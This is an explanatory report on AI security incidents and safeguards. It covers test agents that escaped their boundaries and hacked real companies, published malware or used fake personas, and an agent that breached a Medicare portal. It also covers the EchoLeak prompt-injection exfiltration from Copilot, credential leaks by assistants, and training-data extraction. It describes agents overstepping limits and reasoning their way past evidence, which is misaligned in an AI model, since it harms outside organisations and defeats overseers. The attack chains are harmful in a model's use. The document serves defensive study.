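Opus 4.7's fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. When the agent had trouble reaching the fictional company, it found the real one online and attacked it. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 real machines had run it. Anthropic believes the machines all belonged to security companies that routinely inspect new packages.

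The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything.

### How the agents read the evidence

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had received false information about where they were. By September it had changed its view, and it now attributes them partly to "biased reasoning", meaning the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and partly to recklessness.

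Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was working on real systems. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificates on its connections and partly because the date was 2026. Anthropic later showed each tool result from the run separately to other copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real system. They said yes for 79% of the results. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly judged about 1% to be real. Asking the question may explain part of that gap, because the model had not addressed whether 27% of the results were real. But it had described the other 72% as part of the simulation.

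Anthropic also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and it still looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of those replays.

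A false description of a boundary can therefore do more harm than no description, because the agent may treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if its prompt had told them that they had internet access.

### The same tester, other developers

Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access and that the model exploited a flaw in an outside service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the company's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar break-in from Irregular's tests, in which a real domain again matched a fictional target's name.

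Google's Gemini gained access to three real companies' systems during a security test in May. One company had the same name as the test's fictional target, and Gemini guessed a password. In the other two cases, it searched the web for the target's name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories and used them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google saw no need to disclose the incidents publicly and did not consider them misalignment, because Gemini stopped each time after identifying the company as real.

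Gemini stopped, but that is weak evidence that it would do so reliably. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but when Anthropic replayed parts of that run, the model kept attacking in most of the replays. Gemini had also entered the companies' systems before it stopped.

Irregular says it has fixed the known problems, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

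### Checking that a boundary exists

Anthropic thinks that careful validation of every internet path before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. A basic version of such a check is short:

```
for every machine the agent might come to control:
    for every kind of traffic (web, name lookup, package download):
        try to contact an outside server that the tester owns
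        if that server records anything, do not start the run
```

The test has to cover every machine because Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise, which a test from its starting point alone could have missed. The tester should check the outside server's records as well as error messages inside the sandbox, since name lookups may still get out, as they did at Amazon. Running the script once from a machine that is definitely online is also worthwhile, because if the server records nothing then, the script is broken.

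Testers can also check whether anyone has registered a fictional company's domain, or use an ending such as .test, which internet standards reserve for testing. That would have protected the companies whose names matched the fictional ones, but not the security companies that installed Mythos 5's package.

A check like this finds only connections that are already open, so it would probably have missed the route through OpenAI's package server.

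### AISI: a limit stated in the prompt

AISI, the UK institute that helped build SandboxEscapeBench, deliberately left the internet connection open in its own tests so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. In late July 2026, it ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked inside virtual machines, and none tried to break out.

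AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake people to persuade a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

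AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but had no rules about using the internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such rules.

Better-worded instructions would probably have helped, but perhaps not for long. Anthropic replayed its own Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. These replays began when the model was already set on its plan, so a rule in the opening prompt might work better. But that rule would also be much further back in the text, since the original run had 1,881 actions.

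Before a run, testers can try each action the agent is forbidden to take from inside the sandbox. At AISI, they would have found that they could open accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and write to strangers. A list of approved sites might not have prevented this if it included GitHub. Testers can avoid this by collecting the tools beforehand and placing copies inside the range.

They should also confirm that the task is solvable within its limits. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible within those limits. AISI now plans to check for this, but some agents overstepped their limits even when they had the instructions they needed.

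The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed for the tests themselves. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. If it had not needed Tor, the alert might have come later or not at all.

### The Medicare portal and the missing alarm

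An agent can get into a real system without being told to attack anything. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that in June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria, Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. On 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

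OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, only outlines the route the agent took. Without an account or password, the agent found a way to send instructions through the portal's public reporting interface and have the server carry them out, which made the server another confused deputy. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, and the defence minister said that the portal held only aggregated data. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had been blocked and "found a way around those blocks".

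This boundary existed, but nobody noticed when it failed. OpenAI's security team reviewed old runs and had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia's mailbox for security tips from the public, and staff saw the message the next day. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without the email.

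A drill before the run would have tested the alarm. In such a drill, someone uses the agent's environment to send a harmless request that looks like an attack to a website the developer owns, then times how long it takes for the alert to reach a person who can stop the run. If it reaches no such person, the developer should delay the run. Kwon's description suggests that an ordinary security test of the portal had a fair chance of finding the flaw.

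A security test should give the agent a plausible excuse for breaking its restrictions, such as a reason to think its environment is simulated. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which review a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them, too, to treat the environment as simulated. Its monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour.

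### How far reduced safeguards explain the incidents

The developers and AISI all point out that these tests were unlike ordinary use. Staff at IBM, which sells security software, agree in the company's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*. They say the testers had given the models offensive goals and reduced their safeguards, and that much of the coverage overlooked this.

That is a good reason not to apply AISI's figure of 10 in 122 to an office assistant. According to Anthropic, the misuse filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells, would have blocked all three incidents it examined in depth, and the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

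This reply explains the Medicare breach less well. That agent also lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, but its task was to look up a statistic, so a breach does not require an offensive goal.

The connection at Irregular was open before any model started work, so reduced safeguards don't explain why the boundaries were missing either. An agent sorting invoices would have had the same open connection. With its safeguards on, that agent would be much less likely to break into a stranger's system, but it could leak a customer file without breaking into anything, for example if an invoice contained a prompt injection. Many companies will rent their sandboxes from a supplier, much as the four developers relied on Irregular's set-up, and they can run the outside-server check themselves before giving an agent any real data.

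## Permissions in a workplace assistant: Microsoft 365 Copilot

An office assistant must be able to read company data to be useful. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using its user's mail, files, chats and calendar, and customers were paying for 15 million seats by early 2026, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Its main boundary is the user's own access, so it should read only what that user could already open. Copilot stayed within that boundary in two failures, but the one in 2025 could have sent company data to an outsider, and in the one in 2026 it summarised emails that companies had told it to ignore.

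### From question to answer

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant documents and gives them to the language model along with the question. The program searches an index that Microsoft builds in advance. The index represents pieces of text as lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, so a search for a colleague's praise of a supplier can find an email that contains "amazed" but not "praise". One part of the index covers files on a company's SharePoint sites, where staff share documents, and another covers each user's own mailbox and documents.

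Suppose an employee asks how a project is going. Microsoft's documentation describes roughly these steps:

1. Copilot receives the question. The company can set data-loss rules, which restrict the handling of sensitive data, and one of these may stop Copilot here if the question contains a card number, for example.
2. Copilot adds key words to the question and searches the index. The search returns only items that this employee has permission to open.
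3. Copilot adds text from the results to the prompt. It should leave out anything that a data-loss rule excludes because of its label, and any encrypted text that the employee has no right to copy.
4. The language model writes a reply.
5. Copilot runs further searches and checks the reply for safety, security and compliance.
6. The employee's program displays the reply and loads any images in it.

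The permission check therefore happens before the model receives anything. After step 3, the same prompt may contain both a board paper and a stranger's email, and no permissions separate them.

The labels in step 3 are sensitivity labels, tags such as "Confidential" that people or automatic rules attach to files and emails. A label alone doesn't stop Copilot from using an item. A company can make the label encrypt the item and grant separate rights to view it and to copy from it. Copilot needs the copying right, which Microsoft calls EXTRACT, to summarise encrypted text. An administrator can also write a data-loss-prevention rule that bars Copilot from using items with a given label, encrypted or not. Copilot may still give the user a link to open such an item.

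Administrators choose these settings but see little of how Copilot applies them. According to TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns*, users cannot see the expanded question. The main fields of the audit log omit both the expanded question and the passages that reached the model. Administrators can keep particular SharePoint sites out of the index, but they cannot switch the index off. To test a label rule, they mostly have to ask Copilot a question and check the answer.

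### EchoLeak: an outsider's email and an employee's access

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a way for an outsider to get company data out of Copilot by sending an employee one email. They named it EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of security flaws. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account.

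The outsider had no login and could not use Copilot, but could send an email to the employee's mailbox, which Copilot searches. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve that email together with internal documents. The email contained a prompt injection telling the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the web address of an image. The employee's program would then leak the data by loading the image, as Bing Chat could until Microsoft closed that route in 2023.

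Three of Microsoft's safeguards should have prevented this:

- A classifier looks for prompt injections in incoming text. It missed this one, which read like a request to a human colleague.
- A filter removes outside links from Copilot's replies, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link.
- The program loads images only from an allowlist of sites. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request.

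The Teams service gave the reply transitive access to the internet, as the package server did for OpenAI's agents.

Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. The attack worked only if the employee used Copilot and its search retrieved the email, so an attacker could not choose the moment or be sure of success. The data at risk was everything in the Copilot conversation, including earlier messages and any documents Copilot had retrieved.

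Every permission in this chain was correct. The employee was allowed to read the internal documents, and Copilot was allowed to retrieve them for the employee. Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that uses a more powerful program to reach protected resources. Copilot was thus a confused deputy, because it acted with the employee's authority while following some instructions from a stranger.

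Microsoft points out that someone who injects a prompt can reach only what the user can reach. This limits the damage, since an attack on an intern would not expose the finance director's files. But the attacker starts with no access, so even an intern's access is a large gain. Attackers can also choose whom to write to, including the finance director.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. As far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. That seems right, but administrators could have limited the data it could steal, for example by keeping payroll sites out of the index.

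Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public accounts, that Microsoft now strips images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content before Copilot uses it. They also recommend separating sources by origin, so that Copilot would answer from internal documents by default and use outside email only when the user asks, without mixing the two in one answer. They did not test this, but it has a clear advantage over the classifier. It doesn't depend on recognising an attack, because a hostile email would never be in the same prompt as the internal documents.

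With this separation, an employee could not ask Copilot to compare a supplier's quote with the internal budget unless the design tracked where each piece of data came from. Microsoft has since made a version of the separation available, and one of its notices lists "external emails excluded from Copilot grounding" among the effects of data-loss rules. Companies still have to decide whether the protection is worth losing such answers.

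### Confidential emails in Sent Items and Drafts

On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, although their data-loss rules prohibited this. In advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February.

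Copilot enforced the rule on emails it took from the inbox but not on emails it took from Sent Items. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, it should have checked both. The fault involved no outsider or prompt injection, and no program misused anyone's authority. It needs a different repair from EchoLeak, although VentureBeat treats both as cases of Copilot's retrieval system violating its own trust boundary. Restoring the missing check fixes the email fault, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak from exposing unlabelled documents, because Copilot was allowed to use those.

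Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". The first claim is plausible, since users had written the emails themselves. The second is hard to accept for the data-loss policies, which were meant to keep certain text from Copilot no matter who was asking and failed to do so for two folders.

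Keeping such text from the model matters even when the user is allowed to read it, because an email that stays out of the prompt cannot leak through an attack like EchoLeak. A label rule is therefore one of the few settings that limit the damage from an unforeseen prompt injection, if Copilot applies the rule everywhere.

Encryption would probably not have stopped Copilot from summarising these emails. According to Microsoft's documentation, whoever encrypts an item always keeps the right to copy from it, so Copilot may summarise a user's own encrypted emails for that user. The data-loss rule was the only check that could exclude those emails. Sent messages often quote the emails they answer, so some of the exposed text may have been written by other people.

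Microsoft had been adding label checks to Copilot one route at a time. *Restrict Copilot in Office from processing labeled content*, a Microsoft notice from April 2025, announced checks for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft then added checks on emails, which it expected to finish releasing in late September 2025, about four months before customers reported the fault. For files, Copilot looked up the label through the file's SharePoint or OneDrive address, so the checks did not cover a document saved on a laptop. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) scheduled an extension of the checks to such files for mid-April 2026.

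Microsoft's manual documents some of the gaps. The label rule doesn't cover calendar invitations, files that a user uploads with a question or emails sent before 1 January 2025, and Copilot doesn't recognise labels that protect Teams chats. Administrators can learn about these routes from the manual, but it contained no warning about Sent Items.

After the fix, Office365ITPros tested the rule by sending a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. Administrators can run the same test with a different invented name in each folder. Office365ITPros thinks Microsoft should have caught the fault with such an easy test, because confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items. In February, it was still unclear whether the fault had always existed or came from a later change.

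### When the user's access is too much for the task

A check on a user's permissions takes no account of the task. Suppose a sales manager who can open 30,000 files and emails asks an agent to summarise one customer's complaint. The agent needs one email, but with the manager's full access it can read the rest as well:

> unneeded access = items the agent can read − items the task needs = 30,000 − 1 = 29,999

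The manager has valid access to all 29,999, though this task requires none of them. In EchoLeak, the attacker could get only what Copilot had already retrieved for the conversation. An agent that can run new searches after reading a hostile email could search everything the manager can open.

A task-limited credential would shrink that number. Instead of the manager's login, the agent would get a token that allows it to read this one email for ten minutes. If a prompt injection instructed it to look for salary files, the mail and file servers would deny the requests. The injection could still mislead the agent, but the agent would have little authority to misuse. Reddy and Gujral make the same general point about least privilege, that an AI system can leak only what it can access.

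The manager's instruction should determine the token's scope before the agent reads anything from outside. If the agent requests its own access after reading the complaint, whoever wrote the complaint can influence the request. Setting the scope in advance works for "summarise this email" but works badly for "what have I forgotten this week?", which could require almost anything in the mailbox. Task-limited credentials also don't protect data that the task needs. If the complaint is confidential, the agent still has to read it, and it can then leak through any unknown route out of the conversation.

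Copilot's own settings are coarser. Administrators can restrict which SharePoint sites it draws on, but the restriction applies to every question, even when the user needs the excluded site. Excluding payroll records this way is reasonable if hardly anyone needs Copilot to read them.

The readers of an answer matter too. Microsoft offers a separate assistant for Teams channels, Channel Agent, which answers where all members can see. According to Microsoft, it checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of everyone else in the channel. It can therefore summarise a document for people who cannot open it. To prevent this, it would have to use only documents that every member may open:

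> usable documents = documents member 1 may open ∩ documents member 2 may open ∩ …

If one new colleague in a channel of 20 people lacked access to the project files, those files would become unusable for everyone. Microsoft instead warns the person asking and lets administrators turn the agent off. Data-loss prevention rules cannot stop Channel Agent from summarising labelled files, so a company that relies on those rules for Copilot has a gap here as well.

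### An API token and a forum post

Limiting one credential does not help if the agent can get another. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes two cases that the security company NordLayer found with its AI Scout product. In one, an employee wanted an assistant to read pages in Confluence, the employer's documentation system, but the assistant's official connection to Confluence appeared to block them. The employee asked whether an API token, a key that lets a program use a service directly, would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

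The company had restricted the connection but not the pages. To keep an assistant from reading them, it needed a rule in Confluence itself, or at least control over who could create tokens. The agent did not have to break any security control, and the employee may only have wanted a convenient way to do the job. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika said that security controls "only ever cover the cases someone foresaw".

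In the other case, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review some software changes, for which it needed one access token. The project's instructions directed it to a file that held the token, but also production passwords and credentials for a personnel system and a business intelligence service. Over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file in ten sessions and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant read all of the computer's environment variables, the settings that programs share, and exposed more passwords. If the company had kept its passwords in a vault that released only the one token, the assistant would have had far less to send. NordLayer sells monitoring for such behaviour, and two cases don't show how common it is.

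In March 2026, an employee at Meta exposed restricted data by using their own access to follow an AI agent's wrong advice. An engineer had used the internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum, and the agent posted its answer publicly without approval. When the employee followed the advice, other staff gained access to company and user data they were not authorised to see. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the exposure lasted almost two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts it at more than two. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that "no user data was mishandled".

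A Meta spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question, and that a human could have given the same bad advice. That is fair, but it means that limiting the agent's access to data would have made no difference, because the employee made the change with their own valid permissions. Meta could have required approval before the agent posted, which would have given the engineer a chance to check the answer first. Requiring a second person to approve changes that open up sensitive data would protect against bad advice from any source.

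### What the audit log can show afterwards

After such an incident, an organisation wants to know what the assistant read and where the data went. Microsoft's audit log records who used Copilot, when, and in which application. It lists the files and emails that Copilot accessed, with their sensitivity labels, and shows whether a policy blocked an item or the system detected a prompt injection. It does not contain the text of the question or the reply. Investigators have to retrieve those separately with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal searches, if the organisation has kept them.

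This is quite useful for the confidential-email fault, because an administrator could search for interactions in which Copilot read an item with a confidential label and no policy blocked it. But someone first had to suspect a problem, and VentureBeat reports that no security tool flagged the fault. Standard customers can keep audit records for up to 180 days, so a record from 21 January 2026 would have expired around 20 July. Premium customers can keep records for a year, or up to ten years with additional retention.

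EchoLeak would have been harder to reconstruct. The log could list both the outsider's email and the internal documents, but it would also list them after an innocent question that retrieved the same items. The warning for prompt injections is little help when the attack has evaded the detector. The saved reply might contain the image address with the stolen data, which would be much stronger evidence, but an investigator would have to know which conversation to open.

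Until August 2025, Copilot could sometimes use a file without the audit record naming it, according to Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025). Office365ITPros tested Microsoft's fix and found that the record now listed the files. If an earlier record doesn't list a file, that is therefore weak evidence that Copilot never read it.

Copilot's log would not cover the other workplace cases. Confluence might record that the employee's token was used, but not that an assistant made the request. At Meta, a log of the agent's actions would contain a forum post, but the change that exposed the data would appear under the employee's name.

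## Restricted data in model weights and agent memory

Microsoft 365 Copilot checks permissions each time it retrieves a document. If a company instead trains a model on its documents, or its agent keeps notes on what it has read, the contents can appear in an answer without a permission check.

### Why a file permission stops working after training

Suppose only the HR department may open a list of salaries, and the company fine-tunes its assistant on all its internal files. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data.)

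```
training:    the training program opens the salary list   → permission check
answering:   the model computes a reply from its weights  → no file opens, no check
```

The file server checked the training program's access, not the employee's, perhaps months before any employee asked a question. Taking away an employee's access or deleting the list doesn't change the weights. A sandbox can't block the weights either, because the agent needs its model to work. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) call this a critical security risk of fine-tuning on internal data in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*.

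In an early demonstration, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018, *The Secret Sharer*) trained a very small model on five megabytes of financial news, to which they had added one sentence containing a social security number. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number. It had memorized the number even though it was too small to memorize the whole dataset.

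### How much text production models give back

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, which a model is extremely unlikely to produce by chance. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

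| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of four books. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised heavily. A famous novel probably appears many times in a model's training data, while a company memo may appear once.

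The results are more worrying for anyone who relies on refusals. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, which limited what the researchers extracted but is little evidence of how much of the book its weights contain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also refused at first, but then output almost the whole text.

A model's output can match a document exactly even when the text didn't come from its weights. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it, which the model will do whether or not it was trained on the passage. Anyone testing a company's model should therefore run the same prompts on similar documents the model never trained on, and compare the success rates.

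A model's unprompted output is also a poor guide to what it has memorised. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found that the longest passages open models reproduced with no prompt or a generic one were mostly formulaic, such as software licences, old newspaper notices and coding exercises. Employees could use an assistant for years without seeing a memorised salary that a determined questioner could extract.

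### Permissioned language models

One way to restore the missing check is to keep what a model learns from each set of restricted data in a separate component. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) does this with adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a pretrained model whose own weights stay fixed. Each security domain, a collection of records that all require the same credentials, gets its own adapter. Training on a domain's data changes only that domain's adapter.

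When a user logs in, the surrounding system looks up the set of domains that the user may access, written Sᵤ, and switches on the matching adapters. An answer is "relevant" to Sᵤ if the model produced it from those adapters and the general weights:

> answer = f(question, general weights, adapters for Sᵤ)

The mechanism enforces access control correctly if every answer to every user is relevant in this sense. Jayaraman and colleagues prove that their designs meet this condition as long as users can't tamper with their credentials. If the HR adapter is off, the model can't use it, however a question is worded. This is close to noninterference, because changing the HR data would not change the formula for a user without HR access.

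The proof assumes that the data has been sorted correctly. If someone in sales has pasted part of the salary list into an email, the sales adapter will learn it. The general weights must also be free of restricted data, since every user's answers depend on them.

An auditor still has to check that the software does what the proof describes. Jayaraman and colleagues propose logging in as a user with access to some domain, asking a question about its data, then logging in as someone without that access and asking again. Their measure, access advantage, is the average difference between the two answers:

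> access advantage = average of [relv(answer with Sᵤ active) − relv(answer with Sᵥ active)]

Here Sᵥ is a set of domains that doesn't overlap with Sᵤ, and relv is a score from 0 to 1 for how much the answer reveals about the data in question. The minus sign stands for whatever comparison suits the score. The system passes if the result reaches a threshold, α. For example, if an assistant answers 55% of HR questions correctly with the HR adapter and 5% with the sales adapter, its access advantage is 0.50.

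The researchers use two versions of this measure. The utility gap index compares the quality of answers, as in the example. The domain distinguishability index uses membership inference, a family of methods for guessing whether a model was trained on a text, often from the probability the model assigns to it. The index is how often a record from the active domain gets a higher membership score than a record from another domain. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means the record from the active domain always scores higher.

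They fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-0.1-7B, on five public datasets, each divided into three to ten domains. With one domain active, distinguishability was between 0.93 and 1.00 on four of the datasets, depending on the inference method. On the fifth, PubMedQA, it fell as low as 0.77. The PubMedQA domains had much in common because they were created by automatically grouping similar medical articles. The utility gap was largest on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, at about 0.50.

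For comparison, they trained one shared adapter on everything and put a line such as "use domain 1" before each question. Distinguishability was between 0.50 and 0.59, so the instruction had almost no effect. The prompts for two domains differed by only a word or so, and better prompts might have more effect. But *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that models can appear to respect access rules in simple tests and then fail on real data or detailed policies.

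The experiments also indicate roughly how much a model memorises from a small dataset. After five passes through about 4,000 questions, with ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights, Mistral gave the exact answer to 91% of the SimpleQA questions it had trained on and 23% of new ones. Fine-tuning on a company's documents also shows them to the model repeatedly, so it could memorise them even though most are nothing like famous novels.

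### Users with several clearances

A finance director may need both the finance and the HR domain. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways to serve such a user:

- Activate switches on both adapters and averages their effects.
- Merge combines the two adapters' weights into one adapter beforehand.
- Union trains a new adapter on the data of both domains together.

The table gives the utility gap in exact answers for Llama when a user has two clearances.

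| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Union performs best, but it can need a separate adapter for each combination of domains. Ten domains have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations, although the researchers expect real organisations to use far fewer. Activate and Merge need less compute, but their adapters interfere with each other and the answers get worse as a user gains clearances.

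Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that a gap above 0.2 in exact answers between authorised and unauthorised users is enough to infer that access control works. Merge falls short of that on three of the four datasets, but its low scores do not mean that restricted data leaked. The gap shrank because authorised users got worse answers, not because unauthorised users got better ones, and the researchers' proof covers Merge as well. They prefer the distinguishability index because it is less affected by this drop in answer quality.

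A high utility gap can also hide a leak because it is an average, whereas Jayaraman and colleagues insist that access control is absolute. Suppose a software fault switches on the HR adapter for one in every hundred questions from unauthorised users. The gap would fall from 0.50 to 0.495, which no auditor would notice, but an employee who kept asking could eventually get an answer from the HR adapter.

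*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more careful way of merging adapters would reduce the interference, and found no consistent benefit over plain averaging. Its distinguishability index for merged adapters was about 0.61, against 0.92 to 0.96 for Merge on the same dataset and model in the earlier work by Jayaraman and colleagues. Jayaraman and colleagues want a high value because it indicates that the domains are separate, whereas *PermDoRA* treats anything above 0.5 as a privacy weakness.

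Both readings make sense, because a model scores 0.5 if it has learned every domain equally well or if it has memorised nothing. The merged Llama adapters in the later work answered only about 0.5% of the questions correctly, so their low index may mean that they had learned little. An organisation cares whether an unauthorised user learns more than they would from a model that never saw the data, and neither paper's index measures this directly.

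Some researchers doubt that separate components are practical. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from general abilities without damaging the model. It proposes steering the model's internal activity according to the user's permissions instead. Jayaraman and colleagues' results support the objection in part. On new SimpleQA questions, Llama's accuracy was 17% with one shared adapter and 2% with separate ones, each trained on only a fraction of the data. On the larger RCV1 dataset, separate adapters did no worse. Steering keeps the shared knowledge, but it leaves the restricted data in weights that serve everyone, so protection depends on the steering working every time. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier and colleagues, 2025) keeps the adapters separate and combines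 the responses of those that best match a question. It reports strong isolation with no loss of performance compared with other ways of mixing adapters.

### Planting a canary

A developer can test more directly by planting a secret in the training data and looking for it in the trained model. Carlini and colleagues use a random string, such as "The random number is 281265017", which they call a canary. After training, the developer calculates the probability the model assigns to the canary and to every other string of the same form, then ranks the strings by probability. In their example, the planted number ranked first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up.

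Exposure turns the rank into bits:

> exposure = log₂(number of candidate strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

With 2²⁰ candidates (about a million), a canary at rank 1 has the maximum exposure of 20 − 0 = 20 bits, and one at rank 1,024 has 20 − 10 = 10 bits. An attacker who tries candidates in the model's order would find the second canary on guess 1,024, while someone without the model would need about half a million guesses on average. A model that had learned nothing about the canary would rank it in the top 1,024 only about once in a thousand times, so 10 bits is strong evidence of memorisation even though the model might never print the string.

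A canary the model has not learned can land anywhere in the ranking. Half the time it lands in the top half, so its median exposure is 1 bit, not 0.

Memorisation depends heavily on the amount of training data and on repetition. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's email sentence-completion tool, which had trained on billions of word sequences. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10 bits, and canaries inserted very few times left no measurable trace. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, a single insertion made the canary about 1,000 times as likely as chance, and four were enough for complete memorisation. A company's fine-tuning data is usually much closer in size to the translation model's training data.

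An auditor can also run the canary test on a permissioned model by planting canaries in the HR data and measuring their exposure while logged in as a salesperson. If the separation works, the canaries should rank no better than strings that nobody planted.

Low exposure is still not proof that a model learned nothing, for several reasons:

- A canary stands in for real secrets, which may be repeated more often. A random number may occur once in the training data, while a client's name runs through forty email threads.
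- Exposure concerns one exact string. A model could fail to rank a sentence about a planned merger highly and still answer "yes" when asked whether the two companies are in talks.
- The maximum depends on the number of candidates. If a salary must fall into one of four bands, full disclosure amounts to only log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
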